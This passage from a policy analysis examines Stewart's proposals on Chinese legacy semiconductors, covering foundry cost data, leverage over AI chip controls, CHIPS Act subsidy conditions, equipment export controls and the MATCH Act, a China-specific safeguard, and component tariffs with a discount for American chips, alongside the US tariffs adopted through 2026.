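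The foundry figures are closer to Stewart's subject and come from the BIS survey, which asked 22 chip suppliers about their use of Chinese-owned foundries. A typical saving of 10 per cent is enough to win orders, and suppliers gave cost as a reason for their choice of foundry for 54 per cent of their products. But the saving is much smaller than the two-thirds gap in silicon carbide, and for more than a quarter of the wafers the Chinese foundry was no cheaper.

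Stewart accused China of "unfairly and illegally selling below competitors' prices", but low prices don't prove unfair trade. Undercutting a rival isn't dumping under the law she once practised. The test for dumping compares an export price with the exporter's home price or costs, and none of her comparisons does that. Triolo thought better cost control was a more likely explanation for the low prices than subsidies alone.

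### Counting the Chinese chips in American products

In 2024 the United States imported $2.1 billion of semiconductors directly from China. These made up 5 per cent of its chip imports by value but 34 per cent by number, or over 15 billion pieces. The shares differ because Chinese chips are cheaper. Stewart's figures work out to an average of about 14 cents each, against roughly $1.40 for chips from elsewhere. Most of the Chinese chips were simple parts such as diodes and transistors, and only 1.6 billion were integrated circuits, which combine many components on one chip.

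Value is a poor measure of dependence, since a car may be impossible to finish without a 14-cent part. Customs officers also record a chip as a chip only when it arrives on its own, so both percentages leave out chips inside other products, such as phones, routers and dashboards. This is probably the main way Chinese chips enter the country.

BIS tried to measure these hidden chips by collecting data from 97 companies with nearly $3 trillion in combined revenue. It estimated that at least two-thirds of their products contained a chip from a Chinese-owned foundry. Stewart quoted its conclusion that the use of these chips is "pervasive". BIS immediately added that it is "also shallow", because they made up only 2.8 per cent of the chips in the companies' products by number and 1.3 per cent by value. Stewart leaves this out of her passage on imports, though it is the best available estimate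 of what she says is hard to quantify.

The estimate is uncertain because about 44 per cent of the companies couldn't tell whether their products contained such chips, and three large firms accounted for 80 per cent of the Chinese chips that BIS identified. It also excludes chips from foreign-owned factories in China. With those included, products likely to contain a chip made in China accounted for 84 per cent of sales.

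### Leverage over AI chip controls

Only Stewart's last claim, that Beijing could retaliate against controls on advanced chips, connects older chips to AI. Beijing might make Washington hold back on those controls just by threatening to cut off supplies of older chips.

She cites steel as a precedent for how China gains a market. Chinese producers kept adding capacity after the 2008 financial crisis while companies that had to make a profit cut back, and China now has nearly half of the world's steelmaking capacity. She cites critical minerals as a precedent for what Beijing may do with such a position. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to American controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Stewart co-wrote a Silverado report on these restrictions, *What's Next for China's Critical Minerals Hit List?*, in January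 2025. USTR cited the same minerals as evidence that China is willing to use dependence to coerce other countries. China was still tightly restricting exports of rare earth compounds and metals in August 2026, according to a Silverado notice that now accompanies *China's Acts, Policies, and Practices Related to Targeting of the Semiconductor Industry* (Silverado, 2025).

Minerals are an imperfect guide to chips because China dominates the refining of several minerals, while Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Europe and the United States also make older chips. If Chinese foundries supply only about 3 per cent of the chips in American products, a Chinese cut-off looks survivable.

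That average includes parts that are hard to replace. BIS found that no other foundry was available for 31 per cent of the chips that American suppliers had Chinese foundries make. Switching is slow even where there is an alternative, because makers of cars and medical devices have to test and approve each new part. The 2021 chip shortage, which was not caused by coercion, cost carmakers an estimated $210 billion in revenue, according to Ebrahimi.

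In October 2025, four months after Stewart's testimony, the Dutch government had intervened in the running of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, and Beijing then blocked exports from the company's plant in China. Honda halted a factory in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada because it lacked simple, cheap chips. Beijing relaxed the ban within weeks. The episode supports Stewart's argument about how much damage such a cutoff can do. But Nexperia makes many of its wafers in Europe and sends them to China for packaging, so China can have leverage over chips that a count of Chinese foundries would miss.

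A harder objection for Stewart is that American controls helped create the problem. Triolo argued that the controls sped up China's expansion in older chips by keeping companies such as SMIC from concentrating on advanced ones and by encouraging Chinese buyers to look for domestic suppliers. Cao told the USTR hearing that unpredictable restrictions had pushed Chinese companies away from American chips. If they are right, each new control on AI chips gives China another reason to build the capacity that Stewart fears. She would respond by also restricting the equipment used to make older chips.

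## Her proposals on export controls, tariffs and subsidies

Stewart wants the US government to respond to China's expansion in older chips with subsidies, export controls and tariffs at the same time. In her 2025 testimony, she called this strategy "Build, Protect, Promote". She conceded that it has costs, such as lost tax revenue, but argued that the measures would achieve more together than one at a time, since a new American factory does little good if its customers buy cheaper Chinese chips instead.

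### Conditions on subsidies

In February 2022, both houses of Congress had bills that would give the chip industry $52 billion. Kilcrease and Stewart (2022), in *How Congress Can Ensure CHIPS Act Funding Advances National Security Interests*, asked for stricter conditions on the money. Emily Kilcrease, of the Center for a New American Security, had also been a Deputy Assistant USTR.

They wanted the Commerce Department or an independent body to forecast American chip needs and world supply over the next 5, 10 and 20 years. Commerce would then apply a "strategic benefit test" to each application. Under the test, it would favour chips that the United States has to make at home, such as those for some military uses, over chips it could safely buy from allies. It would also consider whether the company was building up its American operations relative to those in adversary countries such as China.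 Applicants would have to disclose, in confidence, their business in those countries and any subsidies they received there.

For projects that passed, Commerce would work out the smallest subsidy needed. Kilcrease and Stewart cited an industry-backed estimate that an American factory costs about 30 per cent more than one in a competing country, and that subsidies explain 40 to 70 per cent of the difference. If a factory costs $10 billion abroad, the gap is $3 billion, and subsidies account for $1.2 billion to $2.1 billion of it. Commerce would check such figures, allow for American advantages such as strong patent protection, and subtract any other public money the company could get.

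The CHIPS and Science Act, which became law in August 2022, does some of this. Under the law, Commerce must give priority to projects that fill gaps in the domestic supply chain and secure supplies for national security, which is close to the strategic benefit test. The law goes further than disclosure on China by barring companies that take the money from significantly expanding chipmaking there for ten years. But the ban exempts production of older chips that mainly serves the Chinese market, and older chips later became Stewart's main concern. The law doesn't include their subsidy calculation, though Commerce did ask applicants for detailed financial projections.

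Kilcrease and Stewart rejected the objection that such subsidies copy China's, arguing that American support would be targeted and temporary because recipients had to show that their factories could survive without more federal money. Three years later, Stewart asked Congress to extend the industry's investment tax credit for at least another ten years, which makes American support harder to distinguish from China's. She noted that building a chip factory costs 37 to 50 per cent more in the United States than in major chipmaking countries such as China. The industry will need support for as long as that gap remains.

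She also wanted the credit to cover semiconductor-grade polysilicon and materials such as silicon carbide. In July 2025, a month after she testified, Congress raised the credit from 25 to 35 per cent of qualifying investment but kept the requirement that construction begin by the end of 2026.

### Equipment for older chips

Stewart would extend American export controls to the equipment used to make older chips, along with the parts and tools that keep it running. Chipmaking machines need frequent maintenance, so these controls would also affect factories that China has already equipped.

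Other countries sell such machines too. In 2022, American companies earned 47 per cent of the industry's worldwide revenue, Japanese companies 26 per cent and EU companies 18 per cent. Stewart accepts that controls on American firms alone would hand the Chinese market to their Japanese and Dutch competitors. She would first offer Japan and the Netherlands lower American tariffs on some of their exports if they adopted matching controls. If they refused, Washington could use the foreign direct product rule to block their sales of machines that rely on American technology. According to Silverado Policy Accelerator's *Bill to ban sale of key AI chipmaking equipment to China*, she told NBC News that she preferred cooperation, with "backstopping tools" as a last resort.

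In *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025) argues for applying pressure sooner. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a House subcommittee that weaker Dutch and Japanese controls were shifting business away from American firms. He wanted to suspend both countries' exemptions from some of Washington's extraterritorial rules until their controls matched American ones.

Allied companies would lose a lot of business. ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, could lose up to $9 billion in sales under a bill now before Congress, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Lower tariffs on other Dutch goods wouldn't compensate ASML. Some of the lost business would go to Chinese toolmakers. Silverado tracked 19 of them, whose combined revenue rose from $3.2 billion in 2021 to $9.1 billion in 2024. Stewart makes the fairly modest claim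 that the controls would stop China's expansion or "at least delay" it.

Equipment controls can also work against her aim of attracting factories to the United States. Lee (2026) reported in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* that Solidigm, a subsidiary of the Korean memory maker SK hynix, dropped plans for two plants in New York worth about $45 billion. SK hynix had expected sales from its factory in Dalian, China, to help pay for the plants, but the US government hadn't granted it the licences it needed to send more American equipment to Dalian.

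Stewart also proposed two new laws. One would let Commerce temporarily block exports of American equipment or technology that China was buying in order to dominate part of a supply chain. It would apply in any sector covered by Made in China 2025, Beijing's industrial plan, but only where China was likely to use its position against the United States. Officials could restrict technology too widely available for ordinary controls. The proposal's weakness, as Stewart acknowledged, is that China could buy such technology elsewhere unless allies joined in.

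The other law would make equipment companies that take federal money or tax credits serve American and allied customers before Chinese ones. Nvidia lobbied against the Gain AI Act, a bill with a similar aim for AI chips, and Congress dropped it from the 2025 defence package.

The MATCH Act, a 2026 bill, resembles Stewart's main proposal in seeking allies' cooperation before compelling it, but it relies on a deadline, while she would offer lower tariffs. The bill would give allies 150 days to align their controls with Washington's, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. If they didn't, the United States would restrict their equipment. Negotiators softened the servicing rules, so companies such as ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines in China but wouldn't face an outright ban.

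*Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the bill targets immersion deep ultraviolet lithography machines, among others. Chipmakers use these machines for 28-nanometre and more advanced chips. The bill would therefore affect the newest chips that Stewart calls foundational, but many older processes don't need immersion machines.

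The Dutch government has strongly resisted the MATCH Act. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma said the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and warned that ASML might be unable to do any business in China, according to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026). He was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill and considering countermeasures if it passed. The Dutch parliament told Congress that the bill could undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

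In July 2026, members of Congress moved to attach the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the annual defence bill. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, backed them on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). This was the last approval the bills needed to join the package, according to Faisal, but Congress had not yet voted on the package.

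### A new China safeguard

Stewart's tariff proposals start with Section 421, which guarded against surges of Chinese imports until it expired in 2013. Under that law, the International Trade Commission decided whether imports were rising fast enough to disrupt the American market, and the president then decided whether to act.

She proposes that Commerce or the Commission continuously monitor Chinese exports, production and factory capacity so that Washington can act before a surge does damage. She would also lower the standard for proving a threat and cover goods from third countries that Chinese companies use as export bases. Penalties could include exclusion from public procurement and from some kinds of investment.

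When China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), it agreed to let other members use such safeguards for twelve years. That consent has expired, so a new safeguard aimed only at China would probably break WTO rules, which generally require safeguards to apply to imports from every country. Stewart replied that China had benefited from the expiry without making the market reforms it had promised, and she suggested that other members pass similar laws. Her reply doesn't solve the legal problem, though it is a reasonable political argument.

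Her updates also don't address the president's power to refuse relief, which is why companies won so little protection under the original law. Better monitoring wouldn't help if a president didn't want to act. President George W. Bush refused relief in all four cases in which the Commission found disruption, and President Obama granted it once, with tariffs on Chinese tyres in 2009.

### Tariffs on chips inside other products

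The chips that the United States imports directly from China are worth little in total, so Stewart argued that a tariff on those alone would be ineffective. She proposed component tariffs, which would also apply to chips inside phones, cars and other imports. Importers would pay based on the chips' value and the country where they were fabricated, regardless of where the final product was assembled.

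If a $200 router from Vietnam contains $4 of Chinese chips, a 25 per cent component tariff would add $1 to its cost, whereas a 25 per cent tariff on the whole router would add $50. The smaller charge would raise consumer prices less but may not change what manufacturers buy. An 11 per cent tariff would cancel the 10 per cent discount typical of Chinese foundries, yet the manufacturer might still pay it to avoid redesigning and retesting a product over a few cents per chip.

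Stewart would also consider taxing chips from any country whose supplies China could disrupt. She reasoned that if the tariff applied only to Chinese chips, buyers would mostly switch to other Asian producers rather than American ones. This is a change from 2022, when she and Kilcrease wrote that chips from allies could meet many American security needs "just as well" as domestic ones. Including these countries would make the tariff much broader, whereas Mihalick (2026) argued for a more targeted policy in *Broad Tariffs on Semiconductors Risk Economic Harm and American Security*. Chinese analysts said chip tariffs would raise costs along the supply chain and distort investment, according to Ma (2026) in *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism*.

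Silverado proposed component tariffs to USTR in June 2024 and returned to them in May 2025 in a filing with Commerce, *Silverado Comments on Section 232 National Security Investigation*. In its testimony for the Section 301 case on Chinese chips, it called such a system "viable" if the government designed it with industry. The steel tariffs are a partial precedent, since in 2025 they applied to many finished goods according to the value of the steel inside them. Chips are harder to count because one product can contain hundreds from different factories.

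Stewart proposed "Know Your Chip" legislation because many importers don't know where their chips come from. It would require them to find out where the chips in their products were designed and fabricated, and would be phased in, starting with the riskiest products. She cited American rules for tracing cotton and seafood as precedents. The seafood programme covers more than 1,100 species, but each catch has one origin, while the chips in a single car can have many. An importer would have to get the information from suppliers several steps away, who may treat their choice of foundry as a trade secret.

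The tracing rule would probably have to come before the component tariff. Without it, customs officers couldn't check what importers declared, and the companies that knew least about their products might pay the least in tariffs.

### A discount for American chips

Stewart would also lower tariffs on imports that contain American chips. Customs would multiply the value of those chips by a set number and subtract the result from the value of the product before calculating the duty:

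duty = tariff rate × (product value − multiplier × value of American chips)

In her example, a $100 product contains $10 of American chips and the multiplier is 4. Customs subtracts $40 and values the product at $60, so a 10 per cent tariff costs $6 instead of $10. The duty falls steadily as the American content rises:

| American chips in a $100 product | Value for tariff purposes | Duty at 10 per cent |
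|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 | $10 |
| $5 | $80 | $8 |
| $10 | $60 | $6 |
| $20 | $20 | $2 |
| $25 | $0 | $0 |

With a multiplier of 4, the duty reaches zero at 25 per cent American chip content, whatever the tariff rate. Above that share, the formula gives a negative duty, so the scheme would need a floor at zero, and adding more American chips would not reduce the duty further.

The incentive can be large. For example, a $100 product containing $10 of foreign chips might cost the importer $110 with duty. If equivalent American chips cost $15.70, the product's value rises to $105.70, but customs subtracts $62.80 before calculating the duty, which falls to about $4.30. The total is again $110, so the importer could pay up to 57 per cent more for American chips without losing money.

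At a tariff of 2 per cent, however, the same multiplier would cover a premium of less than 9 per cent. Stewart said the government could adjust the multiplier, but no adjustment would produce a discount on duty-free goods. Smartphones and laptops normally enter the United States duty-free, so they would get no discount without a new tariff.

The formula also rewards value, but Stewart is worried about dependence on cheap parts. Importers would pay no duty on a $100 product with one $25 American processor, even if every other chip in it came from China. She could fix this by counting only foundational chips, or by also charging a component tariff on the Chinese chips.

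### The tariffs Washington has adopted

In February 2026, in a ruling Stewart discussed on Forbes Newsroom, the Supreme Court held by 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not authorise President Trump's "Liberation Day" tariffs, as Silverado noted. The ruling did not affect the legal basis for her proposed component tariffs, which relied on Section 232 or Section 301. But it removed broad tariffs that her discount for American chips could have reduced. It also made tariff cuts harder to offer to allies, because the president had been able to change the emergency tariffs quickly and without an investigation.

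The Section 301 case on Chinese chips produced the finding Stewart wanted but, so far, little of the remedy. USTR ruled against China in December 2025 but set the new tariff at zero for 18 months. It planned to raise the rate in June 2027 and announce the new figure at least 30 days beforehand. A separate 50 per cent duty on Chinese chips had been in force since January 2025. Neither tariff covers chips inside other products.

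In January 2026, President Trump used Section 232 to impose a 25 per cent tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips, but not on foundational ones. The tariff exempts imports for American data centres. Because of that exemption, $143.2 billion of processing units entered the country largely free of the tariff in the first half of 2026, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026). A review that could end the exemption was due on 1 July, but *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government still hadn't published it by late August.

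By then the administration was considering wider tariffs that would cover consumer electronics and servers, according to Ramesh's *US considers sweeping new tariffs on foreign semiconductors* (2026). On 2 September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said companies that produce in the United States would pay no duty and others should expect to pay (The Korea Times, *Lutnick*, 2026). Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* describes the exemption as applying to companies that commit to American manufacturing.

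A company exemption would reward American production, as Stewart's discount would, but it would depend on the manufacturer, whereas the duty under her proposals would depend on the individual chip. A manufacturer with one American factory might therefore be able to import chips from its foreign plants duty-free, depending on how the administration writes the rules.

In early December, Trump threatened companies without American factories with tariffs of up to 300 per cent, depending on the industry. The same week, USTR proposed considering duties of up to 25 per cent on Korean goods in a separate Section 301 case, partly because two Korean companies dominate the memory chip market, as Lee reported. Stewart had wanted to use lower tariffs to win allies' help against China, but these measures would raise them on Korea, an ally that also makes older chips.
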